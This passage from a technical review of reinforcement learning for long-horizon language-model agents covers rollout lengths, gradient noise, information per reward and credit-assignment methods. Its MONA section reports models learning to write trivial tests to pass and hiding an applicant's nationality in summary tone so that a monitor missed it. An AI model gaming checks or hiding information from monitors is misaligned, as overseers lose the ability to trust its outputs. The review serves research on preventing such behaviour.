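Few rollouts are likely to reach the caps of 300 turns, which are far above the averages of 14 to 23. To fit 300 turns into 128,000 tokens, the model and its tools together would have to average no more than about 427 tokens a turn. The knowledge-work model in *K2-Horizon* averaged about 2,500, which would fill the same window in about 50 turns. In Hou and colleagues' set-up, the token limit will usually end a long attempt well before the turn limit does.

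There is also reason to doubt the second row's average of about 131,000 tokens, which is very close to 131,072, a common context window size. If the agents had that window, nearly every attempt must have filled it. Zhang may have mistaken a cap for an average, or the agents may have had a larger window. Zhang's statement that tool-using rollouts routinely reach several hundred thousand tokens is also hard to reconcile with the table, where K3 is the only set-up known to have a window that large. The statement could still be true of agents that manage their context, or of counts that include the same text again at every turn.

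Apart from K3, the windows show little growth. Naver and Hou and colleagues both used 128,000 tokens for software, in January and July 2026 respectively, and *K2-Horizon* did not exceed that in November. Cost is an obvious reason. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that long rollouts make large-scale reinforcement-learning experiments extremely expensive and slow the testing of new methods. A group comparing several algorithms has to pay for a set of rollouts for each one, so it has good reason to choose shorter tasks than a company training one flagship model.

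### The claim of fivefold growth

The most cited estimate of growth comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), whose company, Mechanize, sells training tasks. They wrote in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that an average attempt at a task in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, produced a transcript of about 20,000 tokens. In their experience, the training tasks then in use at the frontier already averaged around 100,000. They cited the research group Epoch AI's observation that transcripts were growing fivefold a year, and projected about half a million tokens per task by August 2026.

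One of the two starting figures is for a public test and the other is for newer, presumably harder tasks seen by a supplier, so they don't measure the growth of one thing over time. Part of the difference may be that hard tasks take longer. Erdil and colleagues also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, because they were arguing that longer transcripts make computation so expensive that laboratories should spend thousands of dollars on each task. Even so, 100,000 tokens isn't implausible, because it lies within the windows that Naver and others later used for software agents.

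The fivefold rate has weaker support. The essay doesn't cite an Epoch AI publication for it or say which models or tasks it covers, so readers can't trace it from the essay to specific measurements. It may have come from single answers, which grew quickly in early 2025. The average length of DeepSeek's answers to AIME questions nearly doubled between January and May, which would be sevenfold growth over a year at the same pace. But that figure covers only one model family on one test, without tools.

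If tool-using rollouts had grown fivefold a year from 100,000 tokens in August 2025, they would have averaged about 750,000 by November 2026. The longest average in *K2-Horizon* is 62,000, a twelfth of that. Open projects with 128,000-token windows could not have followed the trend even if their tasks had required longer rollouts. K3's window is large enough for the projected lengths, so the estimate remains possible for the best-funded developers. But a million-token window would be useful even if only a small share of rollouts came close to filling it, so its size does not show that the average rollout is that long.

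### Deployment claims and closed laboratories

Many of the largest published numbers, like Anthropic's 30 hours for Claude, describe finished models at work rather than the length of training rollouts. Moonshot likewise advertised K2 Thinking, a model from November 2025, as able to make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the paper on its successor, also describes K2 Thinking as capable of hundreds of reasoning steps, and notes that running time grows in proportion to the number of steps.

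K3's launch announcement says the model designed a small chip in a single autonomous run of 48 hours, and that a test of speeding up GPU programs allowed it up to 24 hours per attempt. It also says that, for a report on the history of specialized AI chips, the model made more than 2,800 web searches and page fetches and more than 1,100 data requests from a terminal. If each returned even 500 tokens, the results alone would total almost two million tokens, about twice the model's context window. Such a run would have needed to drop old material or divide up the work, so it would not show that the model had trained on single contexts of that length.

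The announcement says that K3's training placed particular emphasis on long and difficult tasks. It links this emphasis to a fault in which the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when the user's intent is ambiguous or a minor problem comes up. This is at least indirect evidence that long tasks shaped K3's behaviour, though the announcement doesn't state how long the tasks were.

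OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the average length of the training rollouts for their leading closed models, the caps on tokens and turns, or the time allowed for an attempt. Moonshot cites OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, as an earlier success of end-to-end reinforcement learning, but does not give the length of Deep Research's rollouts. Xie and colleagues complain that the best research agents rely on proprietary models, data and training pipelines, which leaves their training poorly understood.

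Erdil and colleagues' remark about tasks of 100,000 tokens is therefore one of the few public hints about frontier training, and it isn't tied to a named laboratory. Context windows don't reveal rollout length either, since training rollouts can be much shorter than the window or extend over several.

### Evidence for rollouts lasting hours

Multi-hour rollouts are well documented for deployed agents but poorly documented for training. None of the training figures in the table is a duration, so durations have to be estimated from token counts and generation speeds. For most of these set-ups, the estimates suggest minutes.

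At 50 tokens a second, the speed assumed in the date-bug example, the search model in *K2-Horizon* would write its 10,100 tokens in under three and a half minutes. Waiting for web pages would add time, but each rollout would need hundreds of slow requests to last for hours. The limits set by Kang and colleagues would allow 307,200 written tokens, which would take 1.7 hours at the same speed. Their timings suggest that actual rollouts were much shorter. They report the stages of a training step in seconds, with 650 for GRPO, and their method requires every rollout to finish before the step can end.

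K3 is the best public candidate. Writing a million tokens at the same speed would take more than five and a half hours. If tool output filled 84% of the context, as in the search rollouts of *K2-Horizon*, the model would spend 53 minutes writing, not counting the time the tools took to run.

Moonshot also carried unfinished K3 rollouts over to later training steps, as it had with Kimi k1.5. codepointer reports that saving a sandbox's state takes 133 milliseconds and restoring it takes 49, so the training program can pause an attempt for as long as it needs with little overhead. A long K3 rollout could easily span several hours, but for some of that time neither the model nor its tools would be running.

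## How much one reward at the end of a long rollout can teach

Under GRPO, one pass-or-fail reward at the end of a rollout changes the probability of every token the model wrote, including tokens that had nothing to do with the outcome. Longer rollouts usually contain more of these irrelevant tokens.

### Noise in the update

Suppose an agent makes ten choices between two commands, picking each command half the time, and only the first choice decides whether the task succeeds. Each choice has one weight, the log-odds of picking the first command. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the training program subtracts a baseline, the average reward of 0.5, to get the advantage.

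Under the policy gradient, every rollout moves the first weight by 0.25 in the right direction, because a success makes the correct command more likely and a failure makes the wrong one less likely. But every rollout also moves each of the other nine weights by 0.25, towards whatever the agent happened to choose if it succeeded and away from it if it failed. The directions of these nine movements are random, so they cancel out only over many rollouts.

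The variance of one rollout's update is nine times the square of the useful movement. With 100 choices, it would be 99 times. Averaging over n rollouts divides the variance by n, so the noise shrinks to the size of the useful movement after about 9 rollouts, or about 99 with 100 choices.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, call this ratio the noise scale. For a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of a rollout, they prove an upper limit:

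noise scale ≤ C · H / ‖g‖² − 1

Here H is the number of actions, g is the true policy gradient, and C is an upper bound on the average squared norm of ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ), the gradient of one action's log-probability with respect to the weights. If C and g stay the same, the limit in the formula rises in proportion to H.

At each step of a rollout, the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability averages zero over the actions the policy might take, since making one action more likely makes the others less likely. The sum of these gradients therefore behaves like a random walk, and its average squared length grows in proportion to the number of steps, H. Multiplying the sum by a single final reward of at most 1 can't make it longer, so the variance of the gradient estimate grows at most in proportion to H. If rewards instead accumulate at every step, the standard upper bound on the variance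 grows with the cube of H.

Wei and colleagues measured the noise scale in two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a running robot. They gave the whole reward at the end of each rollout and estimated the true gradient from about two million rollouts. When they increased rollout length 40-fold, from 5 actions to 200, GRPO's noise scale rose 41-fold for the pendulum (from 13 to 533) and 28-fold for the robot (from 144 to 4,032).

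The effect on training depends on the batch size B, the number of rollouts behind each update. If the update is correct on average, its expected cosine similarity to the true gradient (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) is roughly

1 / √(1 + noise scale / B)

With 1,024 rollouts in a batch, this gives 0.94 for the robot at 5 actions and 0.45 at 200. A larger batch can compensate for the drop, but each added rollout is also longer than it would be at 5 actions.

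He, Luo and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence from a language model in *VL Norm*. They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer one mathematics question 128 times and computed the update from each answer. In the part of the last layer they plotted, each update's squared distance from the average grew in proportion to the answer's length. The experiment compares longer and shorter answers to the same question, so it doesn't show how noise changes when the task itself gets longer.

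### Why length alone does not determine the noise

In the ten-choice example, each choice had its own weight. A language model uses the same weights for every action, so the changes to the weights from different actions can add up or cancel out.

Suppose an agent must carry out the same operation correctly at every step, and a single weight controls its reliability. With a 1% chance of a fatal error per step, it completes 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰) and 0.7% of 500-step tasks (0.99⁵⁰⁰). Without a baseline, only successes change the weight, and all successes on tasks of the same length change it by the same amount. The noise scale is then (1 − p) / p, where p is the success rate, which gives 1.7 for the 100-step task and 151 for the 500-step task. Length adds noise in this example only by making success rarer, so if the agent cut its error rate to 0.2%, it would complete 37% of the 500-step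 tasks and the noise scale would return to 1.7.

Deriving steady growth in noise with length therefore requires assumptions. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), which proposes an alternative to policy gradients, obtains roughly linear growth by assuming that the reward has little correlation with any single action's push, and that pushes at different turns are nearly uncorrelated and vary by similar amounts. The derivation by He and colleagues leaves out correlations between tokens. *SocialRL* (2026), on training models for conversation, assumes that the average noise per turn does not shrink towards zero as dialogues get longer. Zhang concludes that the noise depends on how the actions' gradients correlate, on the baseline and on which rollouts the policy produces, so length alone does not give a universal multiplier.

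Leaving out the baseline in the ten-choice example raises the noise scale from 9 to 19. GRPO's baseline, the group's average reward, stays the same throughout a rollout, so it can become a poor estimate of the chance of success. If an agent at turn 3 permanently deletes a file it needs, its chance of success drops to zero. With a group average of 0.25, GRPO still penalizes every later token, though none of them could have changed the result. Without a baseline, a reward of zero would neither penalize nor reinforce those tokens.

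*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) measured this mismatch in a search task by grouping moments when agents had seen identical results. The gap between the actual chance of success and the fixed baseline could become large as the number of turns grew. In extreme cases, the fixed baseline produced more noise than using no baseline. One possible remedy is a critic that revises its prediction during the rollout.

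### Groups in which every attempt fails

At a success rate of 0.7%, about 66% of groups of 64 attempts at the 500-step task contain no success and so produce no update. For groups of 16, the figure is 90%. The developer would need about 455 attempts at the same task for a 95% chance of at least one success. At 100 steps, a group of 64 would practically always contain a success.

When exactly one of the 64 attempts succeeds, its advantage is 7.9 and each failure's is −0.13, so the update strongly reinforces everything in that one rollout. DAPO replaces groups that provide no signal, which keeps the batch full of usable ones, but generating the discarded attempts still takes compute.

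Small improvements in reliability per step can greatly raise the success rate on long tasks. If the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, success on the 500-step task rises from 0.7% to 8%, and only 0.4% of groups of 64 rollouts have no success. A model may therefore get almost no signal from a long task that a slightly stronger model could learn from quickly.

The example assumes that errors are independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes reliability measures for agents, notes that in practice errors are positively correlated across steps, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. Suppose half of all attempts have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 1.9%, which still averages 1%. Success on 500 steps is then about 30%, because attempts with the lower error rate usually succeed. If the error rate instead varies by task, average success is the same 30%, but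 nearly all groups on the harder half of the tasks contain no success. Many groups can therefore lack a training signal even when the average pass rate is well above zero.

Agents can also recover from many real errors. An agent that edits the wrong function can read the failing tests and try again. The number of steps is a poor predictor of success unless one also knows how often the agent makes mistakes and how often it recovers.

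### At most one bit per rollout

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford described the problem in terms of information in an October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A pass-or-fail result answers one yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit. The more predictable the result, the less it carries:

bits = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At a pass rate p of 50%, this gives exactly 1 bit. At 2%, the two terms are 0.11 and 0.03, which add up to 0.14 bits. The 500-step task, which has a pass rate of 0.7%, gives 0.06 bits per attempt. Very high pass rates also give little information. Ord points out that many practical uses need success rates above 99%, but at 99% each attempt gives only 0.08 bits.

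In pre-training, by contrast, the model predicts each token and immediately receives the correct one. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so Ord estimates that each token can provide at most about 16 bits of information. The figure drops to about 11 once a model has learned how common each token is, and to about 3 for most of pre-training, when the context makes the next token fairly predictable. As a rough check, Ord divides his estimate of the capacity of GPT-4's weights, 3 × 10¹³ bits, by about 10¹³ training tokens and again gets about 3 bits per token.

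Ord estimates that the first reasoning models generated more than 10,000 tokens per rollout, so one bit per rollout comes to less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents, he uses METR's tests of OpenAI's o3, which allowed about 16 million tokens of input and output per task. He guesses that a million of these were output, which gives less than one bit per million generated tokens. The 3 bits per token in pre-training is about 30,000 times the first estimate and 3 million times the second.

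The estimate for agents is based on a test budget and a guess, and it is lower than published training runs suggest. The search model in *K2-Horizon* wrote about 10,000 tokens per rollout, so a pass-or-fail reward would give it up to one bit per 10,000 written tokens, as in Ord's estimate for reasoning. The rate could fall close to one bit per million tokens only in rollouts near Kimi K3's million-token maximum. Tool output contains far more information than the reward, but masking keeps the model from learning to predict that output.

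Ord's figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either kind of training. Partial credit could raise the limit for reinforcement learning. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task and the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board rarely is.

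Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* provides some experimental evidence. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on, whose capacity depends on its rank. In supervised training on large datasets, low-rank add-ons ran out of capacity and fell behind full training. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even rank-1 add-ons matched full training. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so its rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 add-on had 3 million parameters.

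This result is expected if rewards carry little information, but it isn't a precise test. The add-on could have stored many times 320,000 bits, so the experiment couldn't distinguish one bit per rollout from ten. The result would also be the same if the tasks needed only a simple change to the model, however much information the rewards carried.

### Why reinforcement learning works anyway

By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. R1-Zero's fivefold gain on AIME is compatible with Ord's ceiling and shows that a small amount of information can greatly change what a model does.

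The July 2026 essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts the count of bits but argues that nearly all of pre-training's information concerns details that don't affect success at a given task, while the reward measures success directly. A strong base model already has most of the required skill, so a few relevant bits can be enough, and large gains can appear in as few as ten training steps. The same reasoning explains why reinforcement learning fails on weak models, since learning a language from scratch would take far more bits than rewards can supply.

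To support this, the essay points out that supervised training on a model's own successful rollouts works less well, even though it provides a target for every token. But when the rollouts are freshly generated, that method is nearly the same as a policy gradient, with a weight of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The main difference is that it has no baseline and doesn't learn from failures. Its weaker results may come from those differences or from reusing old rollouts, so they don't show that extra bits per token are harmful.

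Ord's later essay *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's published results that a 10,000-fold increase in computation for reinforcement learning is needed to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in computation when the model is in use. A web version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, says this is consistent with the extreme information inefficiency of the training. Epoch AI responds in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the estimate is based on limited data.

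*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives some independent support for slow returns. It fits performance well with a straight line against the logarithm of training computation, so each equal gain requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. Extrapolations were reliable up to twice the computation in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. Many things could produce such a curve, so the fit doesn't show that information per rollout is the cause.

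### Depth and breadth

Ord suggests that reinforcement learning can produce large gains from few bits of information because those gains are narrow. It can take a model very far in the areas it trains on, as it did with DeepMind's Go and Atari systems, but adds little elsewhere. Ord therefore expects fewer of the surprise abilities that users found in GPT-3 and GPT-4, and expects each new benchmark score to reflect less general improvement.

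*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test. Its ScaleLogic program generates logic puzzles about made-up properties. Each puzzle lists facts and rules, such as "if Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", and then gives four candidate conclusions. Exactly one can be deduced from the facts and rules, and the model gets a reward of 1 for picking it and 0 otherwise.

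Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the richest puzzles for 414 steps raised its average on eight benchmarks not used in training from 49.4% to 60.1%. The updates used about 850,000 rollouts, so the gain came from less than a million bits of reward. Neither supervised training nor reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to correctness reproduced it. The content of the puzzles also mattered, because the average levelled off at around 52% when the model trained on the two simplest kinds.

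This counts against a strict version of Ord's hypothesis, in which the gains stay within the training task. It is weaker evidence against the wider version, because all eight benchmarks test mathematics, science or other technical reasoning, while Ord's examples of breadth include fashion advice and the politics of the Ming dynasty. The puzzles may also have brought out skills the model already had. Thinking Machines avoided Qwen models in some of its experiments because those models' pre-training had included data that improves mathematical performance, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. The July essay and Ord both describe abilities gained this way as uneven.

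### How training needs grow with length

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) reports a controlled experiment on length from before long rollouts were common in language-model training. A small network labeled handwritten digits, one per step, and got a reward of 1 for each correct label. The digits were independent, so no label affected any later reward.

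To lengthen the task artificially, Hilton and colleagues had the algorithm credit each reward to earlier labels as well. They set the discount factor to 1 − 2/(h + 1), where h is the horizon, and varied h from 1 to 256. At h = 1, each label gets credit only for its own reward. At larger values, it also gets credit for results it couldn't have influenced. The variance of the update is then approximately

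Σ + Π · (h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the noise of the labelling task itself, and Π comes from misplaced credit. The bracket is zero at h = 1 and close to h − 2 for large h. A batch c times larger offsets c times the variance, so the number of samples needed should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon.

The number of samples needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this pattern closely, though less so for short horizons and larger networks. Forecasts depend heavily on the size of the fixed part. If it equals the number of samples added by 50 steps of horizon, lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 10 raises the total by only 18%, while lengthening it from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the total by seven. Hilton and colleagues were unsure whether the fixed part ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks. Their experiment left out sparse rewards and the need to explore, both of which can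 make long tasks much harder.

More recent work has improved such predictions in other ways. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, used small runs in two game environments to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times as much computation. Wang and colleagues instead varied the length of the reasoning in ScaleLogic. The depth D of a puzzle is the number of levels in the proof of the right conclusion. They counted the training steps T needed to reach 90% accuracy on new puzzles and found a power law:

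T ∝ D^γ

The exponent γ depended on which logical words the rules could use. Each row of the table adds a word to those above it.

| Rules can use | Exponent for training steps | Effect of doubling depth on steps | Exponent for computation | Effect of doubling depth on computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If–then" only | 1.05 | × 2.1 | 1.44 | × 2.7 |
| "And" | 1.67 | × 3.2 | 2.26 | × 4.8 |
| "Not" | 1.77 | × 3.4 | 2.26 | × 4.8 |
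| "Or" | 2.11 | × 4.3 | 2.62 | × 6.1 |
| "For all" | 2.60 | × 6.1 | 3.12 | × 8.7 |

Computation grows faster than the number of steps because deeper puzzles have longer prompts and lead to longer responses. But text length doesn't explain the differences between the logics. The model mastered "if–then" puzzles of depth 96, with prompts of about 3,000 tokens, in 80 steps, but needed 98 steps for "for all" puzzles of depth 8, with prompts of 744 tokens. Adding meaningless "and", "or" and "for any" phrases to the simple puzzles barely changed how much training they needed.

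The two studies differ mainly in what they lengthened. Hilton and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how widely the algorithm spread credit, so they isolated the noise from misplaced credit. ScaleLogic made the puzzles deeper, which also made them harder. With "if–then" rules, the model mostly has to learn to add one more link to a chain, and the number of training steps needed is close to proportional to depth: 12 for depth 16, 27 for depth 32 and 53 for depth 64. With richer rules, it must also establish several premises at once or rule out alternatives, and these demands compound as the proof gets deeper. The higher exponents therefore reflect the difficulty of the reasoning as well as that of learning from one final reward.

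Even the steepest of these laws grows more slowly than the exponential in the fatal-error example. At a constant error rate of 1% per step, an agent needs on average 2.7 attempts per success at 100 steps, 152 at 500 and about 23,000 at 1,000. In ScaleLogic, a power law fitted better than an exponential for all five logics. One likely reason is that error rates fall during training. The standard training set also mixed all depths from 1 up to the target, so the model could learn from easy puzzles before it could solve hard ones.

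The exponent depended on the choice of training puzzles. In the logic with "and", it was 1.70 with the standard mixture, 2.36 with only puzzles of the target depth, and 1.33 with a curriculum that added deeper puzzles whenever accuracy reached 70%. Doubling the depth thus multiplied the number of steps by 5.1 without easier puzzles and by 2.5 with the curriculum.

ScaleLogic also largely avoids groups without a success, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. In a group of eight guesses, all eight are wrong only 10% of the time. Lucky guesses add noise because they reward faulty reasoning. But an agent repairing a large program can't expect to pass the hidden tests a quarter of the time by guessing, so starting with tasks it can sometimes complete is likely to matter even more.

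## Ways of assigning credit within a rollout

Starting with easier tasks gives a model more successes to learn from, but it doesn't show which actions caused them. Credit-assignment methods estimate this, so that the advantage can differ between tokens or turns. By July 2026, Zhang had found 56 such methods for language models. The oldest tool, discounting, predates language models.

### Discounting

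With discounting, the credit for an action at step t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γ · rₜ₊₁ + γ² · rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. If the only reward, R, comes at the last step T, the action at step t gets credit γ^(T−t) · R. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is a rough measure of how many steps back a reward still gives substantial credit. An action 1/(1−γ) steps before the reward gets about 37% of it.

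With a discount factor of γ = 0.999 per token, the effective horizon is 1,000 tokens. A token 10,000 places before the reward gets 0.999^10,000 of it, about 0.0045%. The revised DeepSeek-R1 averages 23,000 tokens per answer on AIME questions, and the opening of an answer that long would get about one ten-billionth of the reward. Training would shape the end of the answer but barely affect the plan at the start. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) notes that successful training with tokens as actions tends to use γ = 1 for this reason. GRPO also implicitly uses γ = 1 when it treats a whole multi-turn interaction as one action.

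Whether a discount is applied per token or per turn matters as much as the discount factor itself. The successful repair of the date bug took 1,500 written tokens but only six turns. With a factor of 0.999, the first token would get 22% of the reward if the discount were applied per token, while the first turn would get 99.5% if it were applied per turn.

With γ = 1, every token in the rollout receives the full reward without discounting, but the reward doesn't reflect anything that happens after the rollout ends. For example, a fix to a date parser that makes the next change harder receives the same reward as a clean fix, because the next change happens after the rollout is scored.

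The claim that reinforcement learning makes language models short-sighted is only partly right. Without discounting or a length penalty, a success after 300 turns earns the same reward as one after three, so the reward doesn't favor quick results within a rollout. Consequences after the rollout don't affect the reward unless the checker scores something that predicts them, such as code quality. Longer rollouts include more of these consequences but don't make credit assignment more precise. A model may also keep habits of long-term planning from pre-training that later training never rewarded.

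Discounting is still useful for discouraging needless turns, and Moonshot used it for this purpose in Kimi-Researcher. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to guess a hidden number from 1 to 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was larger or smaller. With lower discount factors, the model took fewer turns, approaching the 5.6 they give for binary search, in which each guess halves the remaining range. Developers who use GRPO have instead tuned the maximum number of turns to get efficient behavior.

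Every unnecessary guess in this game is a waste. In software repair, the same pressure to avoid extra steps would also penalize running the test suite a second time.

### Optimizing one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deliberately cut the reach of rewards to a single step, which is equivalent to γ = 0. Their concern was reward hacking over several steps, in which an early action sets up a later reward that the developer would not want to give. Under MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), training reinforces each action according to

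immediate reward + approval

An overseer, a person or a program, provides the approval by estimating how useful the action will be later, without seeing its results. The model can still learn long plans, but only ones that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests that its code could easily pass. This model earned more reward than the one trained with MONA, but its code did worse on high-quality held-out tests.

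In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. Under ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, and a monitor failed to catch this. MONA scored about as high as possible without using nationality, while ordinary training scored higher.

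MONA therefore earned a lower training reward, but the lost reward came from behavior that nobody wanted. The experiments don't show how much MONA would lose on a task where the overseer fails to foresee a good strategy. Farquhar and colleagues expect a real loss there. Their example is move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. They do not recommend MONA for current systems. Both language-model tasks also had only two steps. In a small simulated grid with longer episodes, when approval was noisier, training had to count rewards from more steps ahead for the agent to solve the task well.

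The source of the approval was critical. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model make the loan decision and used the result as approval for the summary, the trained model went back to encoding nationality. Most other credit-assignment methods rely on outcomes in some way, so they don't offer MONA's protection. They can make training more precise even when the reward is for the wrong thing.

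### Critics

A critic predicts the final reward partway through a rollout, so with a pass-or-fail reward its prediction V(sₜ) is the chance of success from step t. Each step then has a residual, the amount by which things turned out better than the critic had expected:

δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Generalized advantage estimation, the usual way to turn these residuals into advantages, adds up the current and later ones with shrinking weights:

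Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ) · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …

The number λ, from 0 to 1, sets the weight given to later residuals. The table applies the formula to the successful repair of the date bug, with γ = 1 and invented predictions.

| Turn | Action | Prediction before | Prediction after | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the parser | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
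| 2 | Open the file | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Run the test suite | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 4 | Edit the parser | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 5 | Run the test suite again | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 6 | Report that the work is finished | 0.95 | 1 (reward) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With λ = 1, each turn's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction before the turn. The critic only supplies a baseline that changes during the rollout, so its errors add noise but don't bias the average update. With λ = 0, each turn's advantage is just the change in the critic's prediction from before the turn to after it.

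At λ = 0, the second test run gets as much credit as the edit, although it didn't change the code. The critic's prediction rose because the run showed that the edit had worked. In an attempt where the tests failed at this point, the prediction would drop. With an accurate critic, these rises and drops cancel out over many attempts, so the credit is right on average but can be misleading in any single rollout.

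A critic also makes it possible to learn before a rollout ends. If the training program stops after turn 4, it has no reward yet, but it can use the critic's prediction of 0.70 instead. At λ = 0, the first four turns then share a total credit of 0.45. In a rollout of several hours, these updates could start long before the checker runs.

The drawback of relying on a critic is bias. If the critic predicts an 80% chance of success in a situation where the model succeeds 30% of the time, training reinforces whatever leads to that situation. When the critic also learns from its own later predictions, its errors can spread between steps. Zhang nevertheless considers this kind of learning a practical necessity when repeating part of a rollout is resource-intensive. One such method, AgentPRM, reportedly achieved eight times the sample efficiency of training a critic on repeated continuations.

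Reach is again a problem if λ is too small. A value of 0.95 per token would carry a residual back only about 20 tokens. Hou and colleagues, who trained a critic for software agents, set λ to 1 − 1/(1.5 × length), where length is the rollout's length in tokens, so the reach is always 1.5 times the length of the rollout. They trained the critic on actual final rewards, which keeps its own errors from spreading.

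Hou and colleagues' critic also skips tool output. It compares its prediction at the end of one model output with its prediction at the start of the next, because text from the environment is not an action to credit. They trained the critic before reinforcement learning began, updated it twice for every policy update and froze its attention layers, which had made training unstable. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy was 97.3% with the full method, 95.0% with one critic update per policy update and 90.6% without the freezing. Replacing the critic with an average of recent rewards on the same problem gave 79.8%.

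On SWE-bench Verified, the critic-based method raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 23.0% to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for GRPO. The 2.8-point gap is 14 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points from chance alone. Hou and colleagues also trained the critic-based method on batches of 128 different prompts with one attempt at each, but GRPO on batches of 16 prompts with eight attempts at each. The greater variety of prompts, rather than the critic, could account for part of the gap.

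*Odysseus* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a larger advantage for critics in rollouts of more than 100 turns. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to play the video game *Super Mario Land* from screen images. In a difficult scene early in the game, training with several versions of GRPO and a related method was unstable and improved the model little, while PPO with a critic improved it much more. The final model got about six times as far as the original, averaged over five levels.

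However, the game is an easy case for a critic. The model received a reward at every turn for moving forward, so it did not depend on a single final score. It also saw only the current screen, and a small image-processing network was enough for the critic. A critic for a software agent may have to read 100,000 tokens of code and test results to tell whether the work is on track.

This difference may explain why the two groups disagree about the best unit for predictions. Shi and colleagues made one prediction per turn. When Hou and colleagues tried that on mathematics with a code interpreter, their best AIME score after 400 training steps was 87.3%, compared with 89.8% for predictions at every token.

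Liu and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO and simpler policy-gradient methods in eight environments and found that results also varied by task. PPO did best on a long Sudoku task but poorly on Minesweeper. They take this contrast as evidence that an accurate critic is hard to learn reliably. GRPO did reasonably well on single-turn problems but fell behind on number guessing and Sudoku, which give rewards at every turn.

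### Comparing turns without a critic

A group of rollouts on the same task contains some information about individual turns. If several agents see the same search results and those that open a particular page succeed more often, opening it was probably a good choice. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, groups steps at which agents saw identical observations and compares how the rollouts turned out afterward.

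These groups can be small, and agents with identical observations may have done different things earlier. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore mixes the step's advantage with the ordinary advantage for the whole rollout. Its method, GACA, sets the mixture by how surprising the model's response was:

weight on the step's advantage = 0.5 + 0.25 × (surprise / average surprise in the rollout), up to a maximum of 1

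Surprise is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens. A typical response gets a weight of 0.75, and one at least twice as surprising gets 1. The reasoning is that a surprising response often marks a point where the model could have done several different things, so knowing the result of the choice it made matters more.

A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 96.88% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores with a limit of 50 steps. The best fixed mixture reached 93.05%, and whole-rollout credit alone reached 85.94%. Shuffling the surprise scores among the steps of each rollout lowered success to 88.54%, so their placement mattered. The calculation took 0.09 seconds of a 372-second training iteration. But each figure is the best result from a single training run's regular evaluations on 128 tasks, and the lead over the best fixed mixture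 is only about five tasks.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compare each turn with the state before it instead of with other rollouts. The method requires a known correct answer. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the original model computes how probable that answer is, given the transcript so far. The gap d is the negative of the average log-probability per token, plus a small constant. If a call changes the gap from d₁ to d₂, its credit is

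log(d₁ / d₂)

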